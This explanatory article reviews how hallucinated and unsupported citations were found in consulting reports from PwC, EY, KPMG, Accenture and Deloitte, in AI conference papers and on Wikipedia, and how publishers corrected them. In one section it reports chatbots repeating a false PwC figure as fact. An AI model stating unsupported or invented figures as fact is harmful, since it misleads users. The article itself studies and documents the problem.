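PwC hasn't explained how the errors got in. In a statement quoted by eWeek, its spokesperson said the firm has quality control processes that it expects "all our people to adhere to". On its website, PwC similarly promises "appropriate human oversight and review" of AI-assisted content. Neither statement confirms that anyone reviewed these four reports. In PwC's revised version of the GCC mobility report, from August 2026, somebody had corrected the author names for the crash article, but the sentence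 about the 69 vehicles still lacked a verb.

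## Running the checks on many documents

Checking references by hand is practical for a report with 18 of them. Papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major AI conference, contained more than 700,000. At five minutes each, one person would need about 29 years of full-time work to check them. Organisations that check on this scale therefore use software to look up every reference, and people examine only the ones it can't match.

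### From documents to suspects

The first step is collecting the documents. A publisher or conference already has the papers submitted to it, but GPTZero had to build a pipeline that finds and scans public reports from large consulting firms. To estimate how common bad references are, an investigator needs a random sample, because a search for suspicious documents will find unusually bad ones.

The software then extracts the references and splits each into authors, title, year, publisher and DOI. Mistakes at this stage can make correct references fail later checks. For example, if a DOI runs over two lines and the program keeps only the first line, the lookup will fail.

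A program can catch some errors before it searches any database. Every modern ISBN, the number that identifies a book, has 13 digits. To test one, the program multiplies the digits alternately by 1 and 3 and adds the results. The total must be a multiple of 10. A draft article quoted in Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing gives a book's ISBN as 979-8-987654321-0. The program can reject this number without doing the arithmetic because it has 14 digits, and the last ten count down from 9 to 0. Passing the test proves much less than failing it. ChatGPT gave the ISBN 9780470521571 for a textbook on electric circuits, which passes with a total of 110, but the reference has no page number, so it is little use for checking a claim.

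The next step is to search for a match. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes how Veracity, a tool from the British company Grounded AI, does this. It searches scholarly databases and the web for the cited work, and takes the closest match if there is no exact one. It flags mismatched titles or DOIs, missing authors and wrong journals. The most serious flag is for an article that can't be found even though databases index its journal.

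Grounded AI also ranks whole documents by how many serious problems they have and how typical of AI those problems are. People then review the highest-ranked documents first. To learn which errors are typical of AI, the company had two AI models write 20,000 papers and examined the references.

Investigators can check many documents with existing tools. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, uses the plagiarism checker iThenticate. It compares the references in a submission with published bibliographies, where a real work usually appears many times in much the same form. Johnston looks up any references that match only partly or oddly. Michał Wójcik, a neuroscientist in Berlin, used Python-based tools to find more than 500 papers with mismatched or dead DOIs. CheckIfExist, a free program, can look up one reference or a whole list.

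### Why a person has to decide

A failed match means only that the software didn't find the source. Some common reasons have nothing to do with AI:

| What the software finds | Possible innocent cause | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| No matching article | The journal is regional and not in English | Naddaf and Quill |
| A partial match | The journal formats its references in an unusual way, or the database has different details from the publisher's site | Naddaf and Quill |
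| Too little to search for | The firm shortens its references | GPTZero |
| A dead link | The page needs a library login, or a program has damaged the address | Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing |
| A working link to an unrelated article | A fault in the editing software inserted the wrong one | Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing |

The last of these has happened on Wikipedia. Between 2018 and 2023, a design flaw in its editing software led many people to cite the wrong medical article by accident. A list of Disney television films, for example, cited a paper about rat livers. That error dates from 2020, before ChatGPT existed, but software could easily flag it as a chatbot's work.

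Ordinary reference tools make mistakes too. Tech Times UK's *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026) quotes a post by Toby Murray, who helps select papers for a computer security conference. Murray complained that people were flagging minor errors as possible hallucinations when the cause was "entirely unclear", and pointed out that Google Scholar's citation generator can make mistakes too.

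Even a person can't always tell whether a reference is real. Nature's reporters tried the link or DOI of each suspicious reference, then searched the web, then looked through the cited journal's archive. They also allowed for the answer "unable to check". A screening procedure needs that third category because a reviewer who has to choose between "real" and "fake" will guess on the hard cases.

Sometimes the person named in a reference is best placed to check it. Google Scholar alerted Guillaume Cabanac, a French computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, that a dentistry paper had cited him. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference listed the journal as *Nature*, which had never published the work, and the DOI didn't lead to it. One of the dentistry paper's authors later confirmed that the reference was a corrupted suggestion from a language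 model. PwC's Brighente reference also lists the wrong journal. Cabanac's case shows that a language model can cause this kind of error, but it doesn't prove that one caused PwC's.

### What screening found at consulting firms

GPTZero published the first results from its consulting pipeline in May 2026, having already investigated two Deloitte reports. It started with *Points of Attack*, a 44-page report by EY Canada from late 2025 on loyalty programme fraud. ITWeb Brainstorm's *Poisoning the well* (2026) dates the findings to 14 May.

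EY's report lists its sources in a table at the back instead of in footnotes, with a title, description and link for each. GPTZero found that almost all the links were broken or fake and that more than half the titles didn't belong to any real publication. According to Raconteur, 16 of the 27 sources didn't exist and four more "may not exist online". Information Age reports that EY Canada withdrew the report and said it was reviewing how the report came to be published.

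Some of these verdicts are stronger than others. GPTZero labelled an article on the security site BleepingComputer "hallucinated" because its link was dead, although it acknowledged that the site might have removed the article. The definition of "hallucinated" that GPTZero published with its later investigations excludes dead links. A staff member checked the results by hand, so there may have been evidence that the table omits, but a reader would also want to see a title search and an archive search.

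The most informative reference in EY's table is to a 2022 McKinsey report on "loyalty economics" that doesn't exist. GPTZero traced it to a blog post on the financial technology site Financial IT, published six months before EY's report. The post lists the same invented report and has a nearly identical sentence about $200 billion in unused points. The reference is good evidence that nobody at EY opened the source, but it was probably already fake when EY's authors, or their software, picked it up.

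EY's report also contradicts itself, which a reader can notice without opening any sources. Its summary values all the world's loyalty points at $200 billion and says that 30–50% go unused. Page 10 gives $200 billion as the value of the unused points alone, which would make the total at least $400 billion if at most half go unused.

The next case, in June 2026, was KPMG's *Total Experience*, the October 2025 edition of an annual study of customer service. It has dozens of examples of companies using "agentic" AI. GPTZero graded all 45 references and concluded that only five accurately pointed to real sources. Another 28 had paraphrased titles or other wrong details, and 12 were too vague to identify.

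The widely reported figure of five accurate references out of 45 depends heavily on what counts as accurate. GPTZero lists a likely match for each of the 16 references it calls hallucinations. For example, KPMG cites "JR East. AI in Mobility-as-a-Service Applications", and the likely source is a 2019 press release titled "JR East Joins MaaS Alliance". A patient reader could find a source for 33 of the 45 references. But GPTZero also notes a wrong author or year in three of the five references counted as accurate, so only two would pass a very strict standard.

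Paraphrased titles are still a good reason to suspect AI, because somebody who copies a title from a page normally gets it right, and a person wouldn't often rewrite 40 of them. GPTZero suspects that KPMG's authors used an AI referencing tool. References 32 to 40 may come from a different tool or person, because they include four of the five accurate references and, unlike the rest, have quotation marks around their titles.

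GPTZero also checked whether the 33 identifiable sources support KPMG's claims. Combining its two sets of verdicts gives this table:

| Verdict on the reference | Number | Source supports the claim | Supports part of it | Doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exists | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unsure | 12 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hallucination | 16 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Unable to determine | 12 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

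The "hallucinated" references supported their claims at least as often as the accurate ones did, though the sample is too small to show that they did so more often. Removing the 16 worst-looking references would still have left eight unsupported claims.

In most of the failures, KPMG describes a company as using AI agents, but the source doesn't mention them. The "agents" in the source about the Dutch telecoms company KPN, for example, are human. A few verdicts are debatable. GPTZero gave one source "partial support" because a human researcher was unlikely to choose such a poor one, but that concerns the source's quality, not whether it supports the claim. In another case, the footnote seems to be two paragraphs too late, a mistake a person could easily make when moving text.

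The Financial Times checked some of these claims more directly. According to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients*, the newspaper verified the errors, and the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed what KPMG had written about them. Their objections are much stronger evidence than a missing phrase in a press release, because these organisations know what software they use. KPMG removed the report and said it was reviewing the circumstances, according to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*.

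Accenture's case, reported in early November 2026, is less clear. GPTZero flagged 31 of 245 references in three papers:

| Paper | References | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture policy report, 2025, with IE University in Spain | 89 | 15 |
| *ContextEcho*, 2026 | 102 | 7 |
| *Authenticity Debt*, 2026 | 54 | 9 |

Only the agriculture report is an official Accenture publication. The other two are preprints by Accenture researchers. Tech Times UK explains that the 31 aren't proven to be nonexistent studies, since GPTZero's definition includes real publications with wrong details. The article's headline still calls them "fake".

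Accenture told the Financial Times that its review of the agriculture report had found "human error" and "no evidence" of AI hallucinations. It promised to correct and republish the report but wouldn't explain how it had ruled out AI. A person can get 15 references wrong, and the flags alone can't exclude that explanation. But outsiders have no reason to give Accenture's denial much weight without knowing whether it checked drafts, chat histories or just the finished text.

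The agriculture report also has a problem regardless of who made the mistakes. It claims that AI raised the accuracy of detecting a cocoa disease in Colombia and Ecuador to 99.1%, but GPTZero found that the cited study was about cocoa growing in Africa.

### What screening found in academic papers

Screening academic papers is easier, because their references are longer and databases index most of the sources. Fortune reported that GPTZero checked more than 4,000 peer-reviewed papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025 and found hallucinated citations in at least 53, or about 1%. Fortune gives different totals for the bad citations themselves, over 100 in the headline and "hundreds" in the article, so the count of papers is safer to use.

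GPTZero screened ICLR submissions before the conference had accepted them. Its tool flagged 9,000 of the 700,000 citations (1.3%) for people to check. The organisers told Naddaf and Quill that around 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged citations. If both figures describe the same set of flags, that is an average of nine per affected manuscript, so finding one bad reference is reason to check the rest of the list. The organisers rejected every paper with confirmed hallucinated references but declined to say how many there were, so there is no way to work out how often the tool was right.

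In one study of nearly 18,000 papers accepted at three other computer science conferences, the share with at least one potentially hallucinated citation rose from about 0.3% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025. Another study estimated 2–6% for four more conferences in 2025, but it also counted references with rephrased titles, which may explain some of the difference.

Nature's news team wanted a figure for research as a whole. Grounded AI drew a random sample of more than 4,000 publications from 2025, including journal papers, book chapters and conference papers. It took equal numbers for each month from Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley. After Veracity had ranked them, the journalists checked the 100 most suspicious by hand:

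- 65 had at least one reference to a publication that didn't seem to exist.
- 22 had references that pointed to genuine publications after all.
- 13 remained unclear.

Sixty-five in 4,000 is about 1.6%. At that rate, more than 110,000 of the roughly seven million scholarly works published in 2025 would have an invalid reference. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 85,000 to 140,000. Naddaf and Quill more cautiously conclude that the total is at least tens of thousands.

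The real number is probably higher. Nobody checked the few hundred other publications that Veracity considered risky. Kathryn Weber-Boer of the research data company Digital Science thinks the true figure is almost certainly higher because the five publishers are large companies with more resources for checking references than small publishers. However, a few of the missing sources may exist, which would lower the number.

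The manual checks show that the references were invalid, but not that AI produced them. Grounded AI's Nick Morley says the problems seen in 2025 differ from those his team found before language models became common, but he sells a tool for finding such problems, and Nature didn't run the same test on older papers, such as those from 2019. The rise from 0.3% to 2.6% in a year at the three conferences is better evidence of AI use, since ordinary carelessness is unlikely to have increased ninefold that quickly.

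Editors see more of the problem than readers do. Johnston rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. Frontiers, a Swiss publisher, flags possible reference problems in around 5% of manuscripts, though some turn out to be harmless. Grounded AI's chief executive, Joe Shockman, says Veracity flags about ten times as many potentially problematic citations in submissions as in published work, which would mean, if he is right, that publishers already catch most of them.

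### Wikipedia's rules

Wikipedia's volunteer editors seem to have made more of their practice public than any publisher or consulting firm. Their guide to the signs of AI writing covers inflated claims of importance, advertising language, vague attributions, leftover chatbot code and faulty references. The guide is advice, not official policy. The editors warn against fixing only the signs, because that can hide a deeper problem. For example, after someone deletes a ChatGPT tag from a link, the linked page may still not support the sentence that cites it.

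In August 2025, Wikipedia's editors adopted a rule that lets an administrator delete some AI-generated articles without the usual week-long discussion. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes the explanation that people can now produce bogus articles faster than editors could remove them.

The rule accepts only a few signs as sufficient. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* gives these:

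- **Text meant for the chatbot's user**, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on".
- **References to papers that don't exist.**
- **References to unrelated papers**, such as research on beetles in an article about computer science.

According to Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing, the rule is limited to the most objective signs, and the others in the guide aren't enough for speedy deletion. That makes sense because anyone can check whether a cited paper exists, but experienced editors can disagree about whether a paragraph sounds like an advertisement. All three signs also show that nobody read the article properly before publishing it, which matters to Wikipedia even if AI's role is uncertain.

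Slashdot's list doesn't include ChatGPT tags in links. Wikipedia editors treat such a tag as near-certain proof that somebody used ChatGPT, then check the article's edit history to find out how. Wikipedia saves every version of an article, so they can see whether somebody added the tagged link with a new paragraph or to an existing sentence. An outsider can't do this with PwC's eMobility security report, because PwC publishes only the finished file.

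In March 2026, English Wikipedia prohibited the use of language models to write or rewrite articles. Editors may still use them to correct their own writing and to translate articles from Wikipedia's other language editions. These restrictions are much broader than those of a month earlier, when *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies* described the closest thing to an AI policy as a guideline with a single point, that people shouldn't use language models to create new articles from scratch.

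The new restriction makes it more important to know who wrote a text. Under the speedy-deletion rule, an editor only needs to find an invented source. Now an article can break the rules even if every reference is sound, and such a violation is much harder to prove. Editors have partly avoided this difficulty by judging the contributor. Once they have established that somebody has a history of AI use, Wikipedia's page on presumptive removal of AI-generated content allows others to undo that person's changes without reviewing each one. This saves a lot of time but loses some good edits.

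Software now helps earlier in the process. Since September 2026, an automatic filter has logged edits whose citations may come from AI, and the editing page has warned people who paste in text containing a chatbot's hidden code.

The editors also advise readers in their guide not to rely solely on AI detectors such as GPTZero. They warn readers that their own judgement is fallible too, citing a study in which heavy users of language models correctly judged whether an article was AI-generated about 90% of the time. They conclude that an expert who tags ten pages has probably made one mistake.

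As with a detector's score, though, the result depends on how common AI-generated pages are. Researchers at Princeton University estimated that about 5% of new English Wikipedia articles in August 2024 were AI-generated. If an expert read 1,000 new articles and was right 90% of the time about both kinds, they would tag 45 of the 50 AI-generated articles, but also 95 of the 950 written by people. Nearly seven in ten of the tagged articles would be mistakes. Editors do better if they start with pages that already look suspicious, and the share of AI-generated articles may have changed since 2024. Still, the risk of such mistakes makes it easy to see why editors wanted a deletion rule based on sources that anyone can look up.

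### Which checks found most

The results are hard to compare, because some investigators counted references and others counted whole papers:

| Documents | How investigators chose them | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY Canada report | Search for suspect references | References to nonexistent sources | 16 of 27 (59%) |
| KPMG report | Search for suspect references | References GPTZero called hallucinations | 16 of 45 (36%) |
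| Three Accenture-linked papers | GPTZero investigation | References GPTZero flagged | 31 of 245 (13%) |
| Four PwC reports | Search for suspect references | References GPTZero called fake | 4 of 104 (4%) |
| Three computer science conferences, 2025 | Accepted papers | Papers with a potentially hallucinated citation | 2.6% |
| Nature's sample, 2025 | Random | Papers with a reference to a work that doesn't seem to exist | 65 of about 4,000 (1.6%) |
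| NeurIPS, 2025 | Accepted papers | Papers with a hallucinated citation | At least 53 of over 4,000 (about 1%) |

The consulting percentages depend on how "hallucination" is defined, so they shouldn't be used to rank the firms. GPTZero says it used a stricter definition for KPMG than for academic papers, to be fair to a firm that shortens its references. KPMG's share is 36% under that definition, but it would be 62% if every altered reference counted and zero if only sources that certainly don't exist did. The Nature figure is more reliable because it includes only publications that people searched for and couldn't find.

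In most cases, reading the sources found more errors than checking whether they exist, though EY's report was an exception. Of the 33 KPMG sources that GPTZero could identify, 14 didn't support the claim and seven supported only part of it. The PwC reports had few fake references and many unsupported claims, and Wiki Education found the same pattern in student articles. The large academic screenings tested only whether the cited work exists, so their rates of 1–3% leave out unsupported claims, which may well be the more common problem.

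A reviewer can read a few sources from each document, even though nobody can read all 700,000. If someone at KPMG had picked five of those 33 references at random and opened the sources, they would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one that didn't support its claim.

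## Correcting a report and the claims that have spread

When an investigator shows that a report's references are wrong, the publisher has to decide what to do about the claims that relied on them. Replacing the references is quick, but checking whether the claims are true takes longer, and by then other people and chatbots may be repeating them.

### What a correction involves

The first job is to find every affected claim, including those nobody has complained about, because an investigator's list, like GPTZero's, is usually only a sample. The publisher also has to look for statements that depend on a wrong claim, such as a recommendation based on a bad figure.

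The publisher can then keep any claim that a good source confirms, citing that source. If the evidence contradicts a claim, the publisher has to change it, and if there is no evidence, the publisher should remove it, however reasonable it sounds. If the main argument depends on unsupported claims, it is better to withdraw the whole report.

The publisher should also mark each change with a dated note showing the old and new wording. Academic journals publish correction notices for this purpose, and they usually leave retracted articles online, labelled as retracted. Without a note, someone who has quoted the old figure has no reason to look at the report again.

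Last, the publisher should explain how the errors arose. This is probably the most embarrassing step, but it helps readers know what else to distrust. If one person pasted a chatbot's bibliography into one report, the errors may be limited to that report. If a team used a tool that invents sources, all of the team's recent reports need checking.

### Why a new citation isn't enough

A footnote should show where the author found a claim. If the cited source doesn't exist, the claim came from somewhere else, perhaps a chatbot's prediction or the author's memory, and adding a real source afterwards doesn't change that.

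It also encourages a biased search. For example, PwC claimed that around 60% of American electric car owners worry about cybersecurity. Somebody who searches for that number will skip surveys with other results and stop at the first page that gives it, which may have copied the figure from PwC. It is safer to look for surveys of American owners without a number in mind, and then rewrite the sentence to match the results.

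Some claims can't be fixed by adding a citation. For example, no published article is likely to support the statement that four governments use Citizen Pulse. If the governments don't confirm it, PwC should delete it.

### PwC's reply

PwC told the Financial Times that it was "updating a limited number of supporting citations". In that statement, PwC described the problem as one of references and did not address whether the claims themselves are right.

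In the rest of the statement, which eWeek quotes, PwC calls its quality controls "Consistent with our approach to Responsible AI", but it doesn't say whether anyone used AI on these reports. It also doesn't say whether staff ignored the controls or followed them and still missed the errors, so it's unclear whether PwC needs to enforce the controls or change them.

On 9 August 2026, TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* noted that there was still no direct indication of how the errors happened. PwC doesn't seem to have explained them since.

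### What PwC changed

PwC changed more of the GCC mobility report than its statement suggests. Between the copies from 18 February and 23 August 2026, PwC replaced, removed or corrected nine of the 37 sources. GPTZero's post mentions only four of them, so somebody at PwC checked sources beyond those in the post.

PwC also changed at least three figures: the number of chargers in China, the year in a forecast about Gulf cities, and the share of the world's population that will live in cities by 2050. It raised that share from 68% to 70% and cited a new source, a United Nations page, so somebody may have adjusted the number to match the page.

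The table shows some of the less obvious changes to the sources.

| Subject | Source in PwC's February copy | Source in PwC's August copy |
|---|---|---|
| China's leading robotaxi companies | The website of one of them, Apollo Go | A 2025 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum |
| Transport emissions in the Gulf | A tracker of countries' net-zero targets | An academic paper on emissions from road transport in the Gulf |
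| Driverless vehicles in Saudi Arabia outside Riyadh | A notice about a service in Riyadh | A 2019 announcement by KAUST, a Saudi university |
| Chart of electric car sales up to 2035 | PwC's own eMobility Outlook reports | None |

The first two replacements look like improvements, judging by their titles. The KAUST announcement at least concerns a place outside Riyadh, but it is weak evidence for a sentence about what was happening in late 2025. The sales chart is worse than before because readers can no longer see where its forecasts come from. PwC also moved two footnote numbers to the statements they seem to belong to.

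A publisher that corrects a fact without rereading the argument based on it may not notice that the argument is now weaker. For example, PwC originally said that more than 90% of people in the Gulf states would live in urban areas by 2035, and that this strengthened the case for driverless buses and taxis, which could bring benefits "in the near term". The revised report changes the date to 2050 but leaves the rest of the passage unchanged. The argument may still hold, since these countries are already highly urban, but a forecast for 2050 is weaker support for introducing driverless vehicles soon.

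The revised report has no correction notice. Its last page says "Last reviewed: August 2026", which tells readers that somebody looked at the report but not that any numbers are different. Anyone with an older copy has to find the changes themselves. After saving both PDFs, they can extract the text and compare it:

```
pdftotext old.pdf
pdftotext new.pdf
diff -wB old.txt new.txt
```

The options in the last command ignore differences in spacing and blank lines. Renumbered footnotes will still show up as many trivial differences, and the command can't detect changes inside images.

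It isn't clear whether PwC has revised the other three reports. Its web page for the eMobility security report was still online on 24 November 2026, without a correction notice. International Accounting Bulletin's *PwC AI reports tainted by hallucination errors* (2026) notes that EY and KPMG withdrew reports after GPTZero's earlier investigations, but by early December there seems to have been no news of PwC withdrawing any of its own.

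PwC has met part of the standard above for one report. It checked more than the disputed references and corrected some claims, although the new charger figure still looks wrong. It didn't mark the changes or explain the errors. In Transforming Governance, the problem is the claims about governments, so updating the "supporting citations" would be inadequate even if PwC had fixed every one.

### The Deloitte Australia report

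Deloitte Australia faced the same problem in 2025 with a report that Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had commissioned for about A$440,000. The report covered the computer system and rules used to penalise jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the published report cited works that don't exist.

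In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to a partial refund for its Australian report. Abdul Ghani, an accounting manager at the telecoms company Ooredoo Qatar, writes that the firm acknowledged the errors and submitted an amended report, and that it did the same after a similar incident in Canada a month later. Unlike the original, the amended Australian report disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model.

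Academics then complained that the republished report had irrelevant citations in place of the invented ones. Rudge pointed out that several new references sometimes replaced a single fake one. He took this as a sign that the original claims hadn't come from any particular source. His inference seems fair, because an author who had garbled a reference could have replaced it with the correct one. It doesn't show that the claims were false, though, and the department said the report's recommendations were unchanged.

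Deloitte was more open than PwC about its errors and its use of AI. It also had more reason to be, since a government department had paid for the work and could ask for a refund, whereas PwC gave its reports away. But both firms kept claims and looked for new sources to support them, and Deloitte's disclosure didn't prevent the complaint about this.

### How chatbots repeat the claims

A correction also has to reach people who never open the report. GPTZero published screenshots of the chatbots Perplexity Sonar 2, ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking and Gemini 3.5 Thinking repeating what it calls fake claims from the eMobility security report.

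GPTZero says that a report needs only to be "indexed, bot-accessible, and keyword-adjacent" for this to happen. This means that a search engine lists it, its website lets automated programs read it, and its wording resembles the user's question. PwC's sentence closely matches the question of how many American drivers worry about the cybersecurity of electric cars, so a chatbot that searches the web may base its answer on that sentence without opening PwC's footnotes.

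A precise figure on an unusual subject is especially likely to spread this way because few other pages cover that subject. PwC's name also makes the figure look reliable.

A chatbot's answer that gives the 60% figure and links to PwC may pass the check described earlier for unsupported claims, because the linked source is real and contains the figure. To find the problem, the reader has to check PwC's own sources.

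False claims can also enter a model through its training text. A chatbot that searches the web can find a corrected report, but correcting the report doesn't change a model already trained on the old version.

The screenshots show that this can happen, but not how often. GPTZero shows one conversation for each chatbot and doesn't say how many it tried. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time it is asked. If it repeated a claim in one conversation out of ten on average, a person who tried ten times would have about a 65% chance of getting at least one screenshot of it doing so.

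The seriousness of a chatbot's mistake also depends on the question. If a user asks what PwC says about drivers' concerns, a chatbot that answers "around 60%" has reported PwC correctly. The mistake is more serious if the user asks about drivers and the chatbot states the figure as fact.

To measure how often a chatbot repeats each false claim, an investigator could write several neutral questions about the claim that don't mention PwC or the figure. They would ask each question many times, in a new conversation each time, and count the answers that repeat the claim and those that also name PwC as the source. Repeating the test after a correction would show whether the correction had worked.

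People also spread unsupported figures without using chatbots. In an article warning about hallucinations, Ghani says they cost businesses US$67 billion in 2024 and credits "multiple studies" without naming one. A chatbot could easily repeat that figure.

### Reaching the copies

A publisher can limit the spread of a false claim by putting the correction next to it. Search software often gives a chatbot only the passages that match a question, so a notice on the first page may never reach the chatbot. Withdrawing a report without explanation removes the original, but people and chatbots that come across a copy will find no correction.

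The publisher also needs a list of its own copies. For the agentic AI report, these include PwC Switzerland's 2025 edition and PwC Japan's translation. The translation repeats the original's 73% figure and has a footnote 1 in the same place as the original's faulty one. If PwC Middle East corrects its own PDF, the other two versions will still need to be changed separately.

### A check before release

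These errors are much easier to catch before publication. Ghani doubts that the Big Four published their faulty reports without any review, and thinks the reviewers looked for human errors and trusted the AI output too much. His minimum safeguards include approved AI tools, standard prompts, labels for AI-written text, manual verification of sources and a review of whether the figures make sense.

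The last two would have caught many of PwC's errors. Approved tools and standard prompts might make errors less common, but they don't show whether a particular source exists. The checks below apply mainly to the finished report.

| Check | What it could have caught at PwC |
|---|---|
| Look up every reference and compare its details with the publisher's record | The invented Riyadh article, and the crash article with the wrong authors |
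| Copy the supporting words or figure from the source into a note beside each claim | The 60% of American car owners |
| Ask every organisation named as a user to confirm it in writing | The four governments said to use Citizen Pulse |
| Trace second-hand claims to whoever collected the data | The blog post cited for JPMorgan's system |
| Compare each number with those around it | The 13 million chargers, straight after 13 million cars |
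| Search the addresses for chatbot tags and ask who added those links | The ChatGPT tag in the eMobility security report |
| Give the final PDF to someone who didn't write it | The sentence without a verb, and the paragraph that appears twice |
| Record who checked each claim and which tools the authors used | Nothing directly, but PwC could have used the record to explain the errors |

The second check is the most important because most of the errors were claims that real sources didn't support. It is also hard to do without opening the source. At 15 minutes per reference, the first two checks would have taken about 26 hours for all 104 in the four reports.
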